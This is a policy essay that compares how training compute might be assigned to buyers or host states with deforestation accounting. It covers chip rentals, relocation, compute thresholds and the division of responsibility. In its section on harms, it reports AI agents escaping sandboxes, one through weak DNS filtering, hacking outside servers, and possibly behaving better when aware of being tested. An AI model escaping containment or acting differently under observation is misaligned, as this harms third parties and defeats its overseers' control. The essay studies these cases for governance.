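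Moffette and Gibbs found in *Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage in the Brazilian Legal Amazon* that the moratorium pushed soy onto already cleared land in the Cerrado, mainly pasture, while spillovers from later agreements among cattle buyers increased deforestation. Planting soy on pasture may also contribute to deforestation. Trase reports that for every hectare of soy that expands onto pasture, at least one hectare of pasture expands onto forest, although it has not established that one causes the other.

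An activity can also stay in the same region but move to a party that the rule does not cover. When Brazilian meat-packers began monitoring the ranches that sold to them directly, those ranches cleared less forest. But according to *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains*, cattle from other ranches still reached the meat-packers through those direct suppliers, and the meat-packers' commitments had little effect on total deforestation.

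Companies have less opportunity to avoid a rule by moving activity elsewhere if it covers all their operations. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector* argues that direct leakage was probably low because companies typically applied their pledges in every country where they worked. However, the pledges seem to have prevented little clearing, so there was not much to displace.

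The soy moratorium reduced clearing only where someone monitored the fields or farmers had registered their properties, and it worked best where both were true. A rule for buyers of compute would probably need a similar way to connect each job to its customer.

### Moving a job, a building or a company

It is tempting to say that compute is easily relocated, but that depends on what has to move.

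| What moves | Time needed | Main obstacles | Account that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training job, to an existing data centre | Hours or days, if chips are free | Long contracts and scarce chips | Host state |
| Capacity, through a new data centre | From a few months to a year or more | Power, water and chip licences | Host state |
| The developer's legal home | Months, in the one case described below | Governments, and ties to staff and technology | Buyer |

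Moving the data for a training job is quick. A half-trained model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under half an hour. The complete saved state of the run is several times larger, and the training data may be larger still, but sending it all would take only hours or days.

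Finding available chips is harder. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's capacity in contracts of five to seven years. These contracts give customers a reason to stay and may leave no capacity for newcomers. Developers can find enough chips more easily by training one model across several linked sites, but if the sites are in different states, a host-state account has to divide the training run between them.

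The amount of computing that moves also matters, because a single training run can move easily but a whole national industry can't. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026. They count over 24 gigawatts in China, about 15 in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 2 in Latin America. If the computing done on a tenth of the American capacity had to move to the Asia-Pacific region outside China, it would fill more than a third of the capacity there, most of which presumably already has customers.

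New buildings take longer, though perhaps not as long as one might expect. Everlyn and colleagues report a pace of 100 megawatts in 12 months for China. A site of that size with as many chips per megawatt as OpenAI's fleet had at the end of 2025 would hold about 92,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their top 8-bit speed, those chips could finish the previous section's invented run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

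The site would also need electricity and often water. Fortune (2025) reported that a medium-sized data centre of 40 to 50 megawatts can use as much electricity in a year as about 125,000 homes. It also reported that Malaysia's water regulator had warned of widespread shortages within five years, even without the extra demand from data centres. Singapore had temporarily banned new data centres because of similar pressures. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American and Chinese companies investing billions of dollars in Malaysia and straining local resources.

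Reserved capacity can also far exceed capacity in use. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a minister who puts the combined maximum demand of Malaysia's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts. That is more than Everlyn and colleagues count for the whole Asia-Pacific region outside China, so it probably includes much power that operators have reserved but do not yet use. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may sign for electricity early to lock in the price, with half of the capacity meant for Chinese clients. He thought up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen" because of new American restrictions.

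### Chinese developers and rented chips

The best-documented case of training moving across borders is that of Chinese companies renting advanced Nvidia chips, which the United States has restricted them from buying since 2022. In May 2026, Tan described such rentals as legal under American law, even inside the United States. The American government has since disputed this in some cases. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the government's statements about earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

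Tan details two rentals. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report of a much larger rental. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report about a British company's Chinese customers. All the chips in the table are from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100.

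| Developer | Provider or place | Chips | Date of deal or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | A data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | November 2025 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | December 2025 |
| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | Aolani Cloud, in Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | March 2026 |
| Tencent | Nscale, in Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | December 2026 |

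The details of the ByteDance and Nscale deals come from unnamed sources. The number of chips also does not show how customers used them. Tan writes that INF Tech was training systems for finance and science, and that its 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune frontier models but far too few to train new ones. A B200 can do about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, INF Tech's chips would need about a year and a half for the invented run, and ByteDance's about five weeks.

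ByteDance's deal also shows that renting can depend on new construction. The chips were worth about $2.5 billion, whereas Aolani told reporters that its existing hardware was worth about $100 million, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). Aolani could hardly have supplied ByteDance from spare capacity, so it had to buy and install the hardware first.

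How much all this adds to China's compute is very uncertain. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million sold between 2022 and 2025 and removed chips sold to China or to companies that do not rent them out, which left about 16 million. Removing the chips that leading American developers use left 11 million, and a closer look at the remaining owners reduced the total to 9 million. Chinese companies could have rented all of these only if nobody else had rented any. The lower limit comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

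The four rentals in the table total 59,300 chips, or roughly 136,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a fifth of King's lower limit, even though the total includes a deal that became public after King wrote.

IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank's brief on a bill to regulate remote access to chips, calculates that renting 670,000 H100-equivalents would increase China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60%. That implies that China had about 1.1 million without them. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total at about 2.8 million. If that total leaves out rented chips, the rentals would add 24% to it. If it includes them, they would add 31% to the rest. The ChinaTalk estimate involves a good deal of guesswork, as its author admits, although a colleague who worked separately, using supply data, got nearly the same number. On any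 of these estimates, counting only the chips inside China would miss a substantial part of what Chinese developers use.

All of this is weak leakage because Chinese developers import the computing, whatever their reasons. The export restrictions probably explain much of it, and that part would be strong leakage. But Malaysia also offers cheap energy (The Star, *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions*, 2025), and ByteDance serves users all over the world, so some of this computing might have gone to Malaysia without the restrictions.

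On 19 November 2026, the United States changed the rule so that it depends on who the data centre's customers are. A licence is now required for advanced chips going into a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides a significant amount of computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the aim was to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

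Within two weeks of the US curbs, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had begun moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to four people quoted in Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). If the Chinese chips run in China, a host-state account will show compute moving there from South-East Asia, while a buyer account will assign it to China both before and after the move. So far only the budgets are changing, and the companies still have to find enough Chinese chips.

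### A company that moved to Singapore

Companies can move too. Manus, which makes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision), was a Beijing start-up whose parent company was then called Butterfly Effect. In July 2025 it announced that it had moved its office to Singapore, as Fortune (2026) reports. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, which would close its operations in China.

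The Chinese government did not accept that Manus had left. It decided to review the sale, noting that the company still relied on Chinese talent and technology. Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the authorities had summoned the chief executive and the chief scientist to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country. In April China blocked the sale. eNCA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reports that in August Manus told users it would again operate as an independent company and would have to delete some of their data to separate from Meta.

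An account that follows a company's headquarters or ultimate parent would have had to reassign Manus three times, though none of these changes required any chips to move. It would have moved Manus from China to Singapore in July 2025, to the United States once it counted Meta as the owner, and back to Singapore in 2026.

Manus is not known for large training runs, so its move probably shifted very little training compute between countries. It is also only one example. According to Tech Brew, other start-ups with Chinese founders have moved to Singapore, attracted by low taxes and good relations with both Washington and Beijing, but nobody knows how many. A developer with thousands of employees and contracts worth billions might find moving much harder, or might have more influence over the governments involved.

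### What movement does to each account

These cases suggest a reason to count compute by place: data centres and chips move more slowly than training jobs or companies. Jobs can move between data centres, which favours counting by buyer, but companies can move too, which weakens that argument.

The claim about jobs is mostly right, within the limits set by spare capacity. Suppose the firm in country A completes half of its 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in country B. B then restricts training, and the firm finishes the run in country G. The host-state account assigns 10²⁶ FLOP to each host, while the buyer account still assigns all 2 × 10²⁶ to A. If a law applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, neither host is over the threshold. The host-state account is accurate, since half of the run took place in each country, but it is a poor way to find out who is training a large model. The buyer account is better for that, if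 someone can identify the buyer from cloud companies' records.

Renting compute makes this kind of move easier. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, so they can in principle change location without selling a building, though their contracts may still prevent them from moving.

The claim about companies has less support. Manus moved its headquarters out of China, but China could still stop its sale and keep its executives in the country. A government that wanted to keep a developer in its national figures could do as Beijing did and look at where the staff and technology came from instead of where the company has its headquarters. That would make moving less useful, but it would also allow two or three countries to claim the same developer. If each of them counted its training runs, the national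 figures would add up to more computing than took place.

The claim about data centres and chips groups together things that are not equally easy to move. A building and its power connection stay where they are, but chips are easy to ship, and Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling suggest that a great many have reached countries they were officially barred from entering. Chips still need a building with power wherever they go, so power may be the best basis for a host-state account.

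A host-state account is fairly stable over the few months of a training run, because a large new data centre usually takes longer than that to build. It is much less stable over the years it takes to pass a law. Congress has been considering versions of the Remote Access Security Act since 2024, long enough to build two 100-megawatt sites one after the other at the pace China builds them.

Demand for a crop can shift to another country after land has been cleared to grow it. Buyers who avoid Brazilian soy can get it from the United States, but the hectares that Brazilian farmers have already cleared stay in Brazil's territorial account. With AI training, the location is usually more likely than the buyer to change from one year to the next.

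Displacement also affects deforestation and training differently. In the simulation by Villoria and colleagues, nearly half of the clearing that the moratorium prevented did not reappear elsewhere, partly because farmers could grow soy on land that was already clear. Training has no equivalent of that land. If a rule in B prevents the whole run and the firm completes it in G, the result is the same model, and the leakage rate is 100%. If the firm can find only enough chips in G for 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the rate is 60%. How much a rule in one country achieves therefore depends heavily on whether other countries have spare chips and power.

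## Whether risk follows compute as forest loss follows hectares

When a training run moves from one country to another, a host-state account records the move in FLOP, but that figure is useful only if it is related to the danger the model poses. The case for assigning risk to the buyer assumes that FLOP measure this danger as hectares measure forest loss.

Hectares suit that job well. The loss has already happened by the time it enters an account, and satellites can locate it. Hectares can also be added together, so a country that loses 1,000 ha in one district and 500 ha in another has lost 1,500 ha. Some hectares hold more carbon than others, but researchers can correct for this by counting emissions instead of area, as Pendrill's group did.

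FLOP measure computing as well as hectares measure forest loss. The operations of a finished run took place on particular chips, and two runs of 10²⁵ FLOP add up to 2 × 10²⁵. But when training ends, most of the harm the model might do has not happened and may never happen, and it could occur in a country that had no part in the training. No one has a factor for converting FLOP into expected harm, as tonnes of carbon per hectare converts forest loss into emissions.

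### Compute as a sign of capability

People who want to regulate by compute treat it as a proxy for risk. They reason that more training compute produces a more capable model, and that a more capable model can do more damage. A compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model or its developer, relies on both steps.

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, a model's loss (the amount of error in its predictions) falls smoothly as compute grows, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for wrong answers that are getting closer to the right one. The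 article argues that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, because a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. So a regulator can expect larger models to be more capable without knowing which skill will appear at which size.

Compute also has a practical advantage over any test of the model, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it afterwards. And because a very large run costs millions of dollars, a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies. The article recommends using a threshold to trigger closer scrutiny, with some way of updating the number, and does not treat compute as a measure of harm.

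Critics would rather judge risk by how people use a model. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare experienced drivers taking big pickup trucks through a narrow city street at 10 miles an hour with inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The trucks are heavier and more powerful, but the Fiats are more dangerous. Likewise, they argue, a small model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large one that never leaves the laboratory. Bias, unreliable answers and disinformation occur in models far below the usual compute thresholds. A model trained mostly on English-language records from North American hospitals may fail in a rural African clinic, however much compute went into training it.

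That is a good argument against using compute to regulate everyday harms. It is weaker against using compute to find the few models that might help someone design a pathogen. Frazier and Reddie accept that compute may be a rough proxy for capability in such cases. They would also let compute trigger closer checks on training data and intended uses. Their own approach has a gap for general-purpose models, because the developer of a model with hundreds of millions of users cannot list in advance the contexts in which it will be used.

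### The same capability for less compute

A more serious problem is that the link between compute and capability keeps shifting. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers should agree limits based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026) also remarked that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of what AI can do.

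According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most of the recent gains in capability had come from algorithmic progress, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. He added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Thresholds apply to single runs, but if he is right, the total compute a developer buys may be a better guide to its prospects than the size of any one run.

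"Most" allows for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models could well have used more than 10²⁶. He guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them, Fable 5.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and then related each model's place on the scale to its training compute:

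C = k × ln F + b

Here C is the capability score and F is training compute in FLOP. The slope k says how much the score rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms, so b goes up when developers find better methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Holding C fixed, the compute required therefore falls each year by a factor of

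e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up with about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, would need roughly 280 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. A year later, it could reach the same capability in 47 days with the same chips. By contrast, destroying 1,000 ha of forest still takes 1,000 ha of clearing, as it did in 2020.

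The sixfold figure is uncertain, though, because the result ranges from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall in compute each year, depending on which Llama generation is used to estimate the slope. After a year, the capability would still take 10²⁶ FLOP with no improvement, but 2 × 10²⁴ with a fiftyfold fall. Older estimates were lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match an early image-recognition system halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found a halving time of nine months, or a factor of 2.5 a year. These studies measured different tasks, so the rise from 1.7 to 6 does not prove that progress sped up.

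More recent evidence points to a speed-up in capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and that AI systems doing AI research probably explained most of the difference (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Ho and colleagues could not have captured much of this speed-up, so six may now be too low.

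Ho and colleagues, however, assumed that better algorithms help small runs as much as large ones. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help mainly at large scale. He gives an invented example of a method that makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If this pattern is typical, a developer with few chips gains less from published research than the sixfold figure implies.

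### What a training total leaves out

Even an exact figure for training compute would leave out things that affect what a model can do. Estimates often cover only the final pre-training run. To show what comes after that run, Kaplan used scores on Anthropic's in-house version of a capability index from Epoch AI, some of which 机器之心 reports.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
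| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

All four are OpenAI models, and a lower loss means better pre-training. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four, but o1 and o3 beat it because OpenAI trained them with much more reinforcement learning. A rule based on pre-training loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. A rule that counted only pre-training compute could go wrong in the same way. Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning as well would help, and according to backslashN, Anthropic has said that its figure of 10²⁶ includes it.

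Compute spent after training is harder to include. A reasoning model does better on hard problems if its user pays for more computing time, and someone who can afford to run 100,000 copies of a model can get far more work out of it than someone who runs one. An account of training includes none of this later compute, so the total is the same in every case. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the compute used to produce a popular model's answers over its life can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

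Distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, further weakens the link between compute and risk. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, and another company uses 5 × 10²⁴ to distil a copy with most of the same skills. The second company's entry in a buyer account is a fortieth of the first's. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute of the final run is a poor guide to what such models can do. That was sensible for their estimate, but a regulator cannot leave out distilled models.

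The second step, from capability to danger, is not straightforward either. Anthropic put four models through the same later stages of training, then ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. The larger, stronger pre-trained models scored better, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest (lower is better). Kaplan called this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for that reason. But if the pattern is real, a larger model could be capable of more harm but less likely to do it, and a FLOP count would reflect only the greater capability.

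### Where the harms arise

"Risk" covers several kinds of harm that arise in different places. The table sorts them by who can prevent them, regardless of who should.

| Harm | Where it falls | Host state or data-centre owner | Buyer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of scarce water and power | Around the data centre | Can limit it through permits and cooling rules | Can choose another site | Very little influence |
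| Carbon emissions | Worldwide, from power stations near the site | Can supply cleaner power | Can choose another site | Very little influence |
| Theft of model weights | Starts at the data centre or the developer's own offices, and can then do damage anywhere | Can guard the building and network | Can restrict access and encrypt the files | None |
| Loss of containment during development | Any computer the model can reach | Can cut the connection, if someone raises the alarm | Can prevent it best | None, since there are no users yet |
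| Misuse | Anywhere | None, if the model runs elsewhere | Can add safeguards, which work less well once the weights are public | Decides whether it happens |
| Accidents in use | Wherever people rely on the model | None, if the model runs elsewhere | Can test and warn | Can often prevent it by checking the output |

The local burdens are the most like deforestation, because they occur in a particular place, happen during the training run, and add up. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) models the same cluster of 1,024 Nvidia chips in several countries. With evaporative cooling, the cluster would use 34.3 million litres of water a year in the United Arab Emirates, where water is extremely scarce, and 13.7 million in Kenya. Immersing the chips in liquid would cut the Emirati figure to 0.57 million litres.

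Emissions vary even more, because they depend on how each country generates its electricity. The cluster would cause 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in Bangladesh, 1,964 in Kenya and 412 in Sweden. These are rough estimates from national averages. A more efficient building would cut the Bangladeshi figure to 9,554 tonnes, but the order of the countries would stay the same.

FLOP are a poor unit even for the harms best suited to this kind of accounting. With each chip running at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster would do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Each 10²⁵ FLOP would then produce roughly 11,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in Bangladesh and 320 in Sweden. An accountant attributing emissions to a buyer should count the tonnes emitted at the site and can ignore the FLOP. The buyer has real influence over these harms because it chose the site, but the host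 state has at least as much because it can refuse a permit or require a different cooling system.

Theft of a model's weights also begins at a site, but it leaves the data centre as it was, and the damage depends on what the thief does with the copy. The building's owner controls the doors and much of the network, while the developer decides which employees and programs can read the files. Neither can recall a copy once it is out. Developers appear to take the danger seriously. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into protecting weights and into alignment research.

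Loss of containment happens when a model in training or testing reaches systems that it should not. The best-known cases have been at OpenAI. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from a Beijing newspaper, describes one on 20 September 2026. An AI agent was doing an information-retrieval task in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it exploited weak filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to contact a public chatbot outside the sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers got the alert three minutes later.

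OpenAI then paused training and evaluating its most capable models, as well as running them with tools, but customers could still use ChatGPT (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). It abandoned the run in question, even though its training already penalised such escapes. In October, OpenAI decided to cut off internet access altogether during frontier training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

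This incident did little harm, but an earlier one was worse. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's AI safety law did not cover that hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

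The location of the chips did not affect who was harmed. Hugging Face was a victim because OpenAI's models could reach its systems over the internet, which they could have done from a data centre in any country. A host state could have done little in the 15 minutes before OpenAI's monitors noticed the September escape. The developer had designed the sandbox, was watching the agent and could halt the run. For harms during development, the buyer account therefore identifies the party best placed to act, but because that party controls the run, not because of how many FLOP it paid for.

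The buyer of a training run is not always the only party running the model. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got out of a test environment, 北京商报 reports. An outside partner was carrying out the tests, and mistakes in the network isolation setup had left a way out. Claude reached real servers, and the two companies affected did not notice until Anthropic told them. Whoever sets up a test environment has to keep it closed, and that can be a contractor who paid for none of the training.

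Misuse and accidents after release are the risks furthest from the training site. A model trained in Malaysia could help a fraudster in Canada cheat a pensioner in Spain. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests and close the fraudster's account. If it has published the weights, it cannot cut off the fraudster's access, and the fraudster can often train the refusals away. Malaysia can influence this only if the model also runs there, in which case the data centre could cut the customer off. Users matter more here than in any other row of the table. A hospital that checks a chatbot's advice before acting on it can prevent an accident that neither the developer nor the host state would know about.

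### Why risk does not add up

A consumption account of deforestation produces a national total, such as 138,000 ha for Germany. An equivalent total for compute would be hard to interpret, though easy to calculate.

Consider ten runs of 10²⁵ FLOP and one run of 10²⁶. The account gives both the same entry. But with the same algorithms, the formula from Ho and colleagues puts the model from the larger run ahead of each of the others by

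0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39

On their scale, that is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. Ten models at GPT-4's level can do more work than one, but they are not equivalent to a single model that can solve problems GPT-4 could not. The contrast is sharper for skills that appear suddenly. Ten training runs of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP total 5 × 10²² FLOP, well past the point at which arithmetic appeared in GPT-3, but none of the ten resulting models would have been able to do arithmetic.

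Ten small training runs can be more or less dangerous than one large run with the same total compute, here 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody has good numbers for the risks, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the large model has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a disaster and each small model has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the chances are independent, the ten small models together have about a 1% chance of causing at least one disaster, half that of the large model. But if ten careless developers trained the small models, and the chance for each is 1 in 100, the combined chance is almost 10%, about five times that of the large model. A regulator can't tell from total compute which situation is worse.

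A training run's purpose further weakens the link between compute and risk. If developers in one country buy a hundred runs of 10²⁵ FLOP for weather forecasting and translation, and a developer in another buys a single run of 10²⁵ to train a model on the biology of viruses, the first country's total is a hundred times the second's. But if only the virus model could help someone make a weapon, nearly all the risk of a catastrophe comes from about 1% of the compute. Forest accounts have a milder version of this problem, since a national average can hide the one district where farmers cleared the forest. The national total in hectares is still correct, though, and a regional account can show where the clearing happened. Breaking compute down by place does not help, because the missing information is about the model.

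Risks from AI models also overlap, whereas clearing a second hectare of forest destroys about as much as clearing the first. If one developer publishes a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a second developer who publishes an equally able one adds much less danger, because anyone who wanted such a model already has one.

### Compute as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this, because a filter can be useful without measuring harm. Airport scanners detect metal, which is a bad measure of how dangerous a passenger is, and staff then look more closely at the few people who set them off. A compute threshold can work the same way if most of the models that could do catastrophic harm are above it and most developers are below it. It can also be applied before the model exists. The alternatives Kaplan favours, such as capability scores after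 training and outside evaluators inside the company, mostly need a trained model, and the OpenAI incidents happened during development.

That defence works for the invented examples above, since an inspector who looks closely at a translation model can clear it. It holds up less well as the compute needed for a given capability falls, because a filter set to catch a particular dangerous capability has to drop too. If the capability took 10²⁶ FLOP when a legislature chose the threshold, and that requirement falls sixfold a year, the threshold should be near 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. By then it would also catch many more developers, most of them harmless.

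Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, according to 机器之心. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this threshold would burden smaller companies and puts the leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOP. His figure may be right for some models, but it does not fit most of the Claude models released in 2026, and a threshold anywhere near it would have missed several that were at the frontier.

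How quickly the filter stops working depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which was Nesov's main reply to backslashN. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and new methods have since made training three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and few organisations can assemble that much compute. If Davidson is right that many improvements help mainly in large runs, small developers will catch up more slowly than the sixfold figure suggests. Neither point applies much to distillation, or to someone who downloads published weights and never trains a large model.

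Unlike a trade account, a filter compares each model's compute with a fixed threshold and does not use a country's total. But it needs the full amount of compute for each model, which the buyer normally knows and a host state may not.

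## How to divide responsibility among buyer, host, supplier and user

A regulator who wants to know how large a training run was should ask the buyer. This does not establish the argument's fifth premise, that the buyer should be responsible for what the model later does. Responsibility for a harm can mean paying for it or having a duty to prevent it, and the case for assigning responsibility to the buyer is different for each.

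The host state, the final user and the supplier (the cloud company that rents out the chips) could also be held responsible for training compute. Climate policy has the same difficulty in assigning responsibility. Barry points out in *Which emissions are mine?* that people, firms and countries relate to emissions in different ways, so it is unclear which emissions belong to whom.

### Reasons to charge a purchaser

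One reason to charge the buyer is that purchasers help to cause the harm, since a factory without customers would close. But the same reasoning applies to others in the supply chain. Lenzen, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *Shared producer and consumer responsibility*, quote the economist Steenge, who notes that a smoky factory may serve a clean industry and concludes that "interconnectedness makes every one responsible". If so, causation gives no particular reason to charge the buyer. A purchase may also have less effect than an account suggests, as the evidence on soy and beef showed.

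A developer has a closer causal link to its model than a German shopper has to forest clearing in Brazil, because the developer ordered that particular model. But if a competitor would have trained an equally capable model six months later, the developer only brought the danger forward by six months.

Purchasers also benefit. The climate researchers Davis and Caldeira thought it intuitive that people who benefit from a process should bear some responsibility for its emissions. Jakob, Ward and Steckel (2020), in *Sharing responsibility for trade-related emissions based on economic benefits*, object that producers benefit too. They measure each side's benefit by what it would lose if a carbon price made it pay for the damage. For a small carbon price, their formulas reduce to roughly

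exporter's share = d ÷ (s + d)

Here s is the percentage by which exporters cut sales when the price they receive falls by 1%, and d is the percentage by which importers cut purchases when the price they pay rises by 1%. The side that adjusts less would bear more of a carbon price, so it gains more when there is none. At a carbon price of $50 a tonne, Jakob and colleagues assign 56% of the emissions from Chinese exports to the United States to the importing country and 44% to China. Russian exporters adjust very little (s is 0.22), so Russia is assigned 87% of the emissions from its exports to the European Union.

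When chips are rented, who would bear a charge depends on what it covers. A charge on all computing would fall mainly on cloud companies while chips are scarce, because they cannot quickly change how many they own. A charge on only the riskiest training would fall mainly on developers, because the cloud company could rent the same chips to someone else. In any case, benefit alone is a weak ground for responsibility, since a patient cured by a drug that a model helped to find has benefited from the training run without doing anything wrong.

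Ability to prevent harm is a better basis for dividing responsibility. Lenzen and colleagues describe a proposal by Cerin and Karlson to give responsibility to whoever knows most about reducing the damage. Drivers, for example, often don't know how to keep an engine efficient. If carmakers sold kilometres of travel instead of cars, they would pay for the fuel and so have a reason to maintain the engines.

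A developer buys only chip time and makes the model itself. The usual objection to holding buyers responsible, that they control too little, therefore does not apply to it. That objection fits someone who buys a jar of food and has almost no influence over the mine that supplied sand for the glass. Much of the case for holding the developer responsible does not depend on its being a buyer.

Finally, responsibility could be divided by ability to pay. When Lenzen and colleagues discussed their method with Australian organisations, one suggestion was to base responsibility on operating surplus, the part of a firm's income that it can choose to spend on reducing harm. But wealth does not connect a firm to the harm, since a rich firm outside the supply chain could pay just as well. A developer that was losing money would also owe nothing if responsibility depended on operating surplus, even if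 investors had just given it billions. Ability to pay is more useful for checking whether the party chosen on other grounds can meet its obligations, since a subsidiary with few assets may be unable to.

### Whether charging buyers excuses producers

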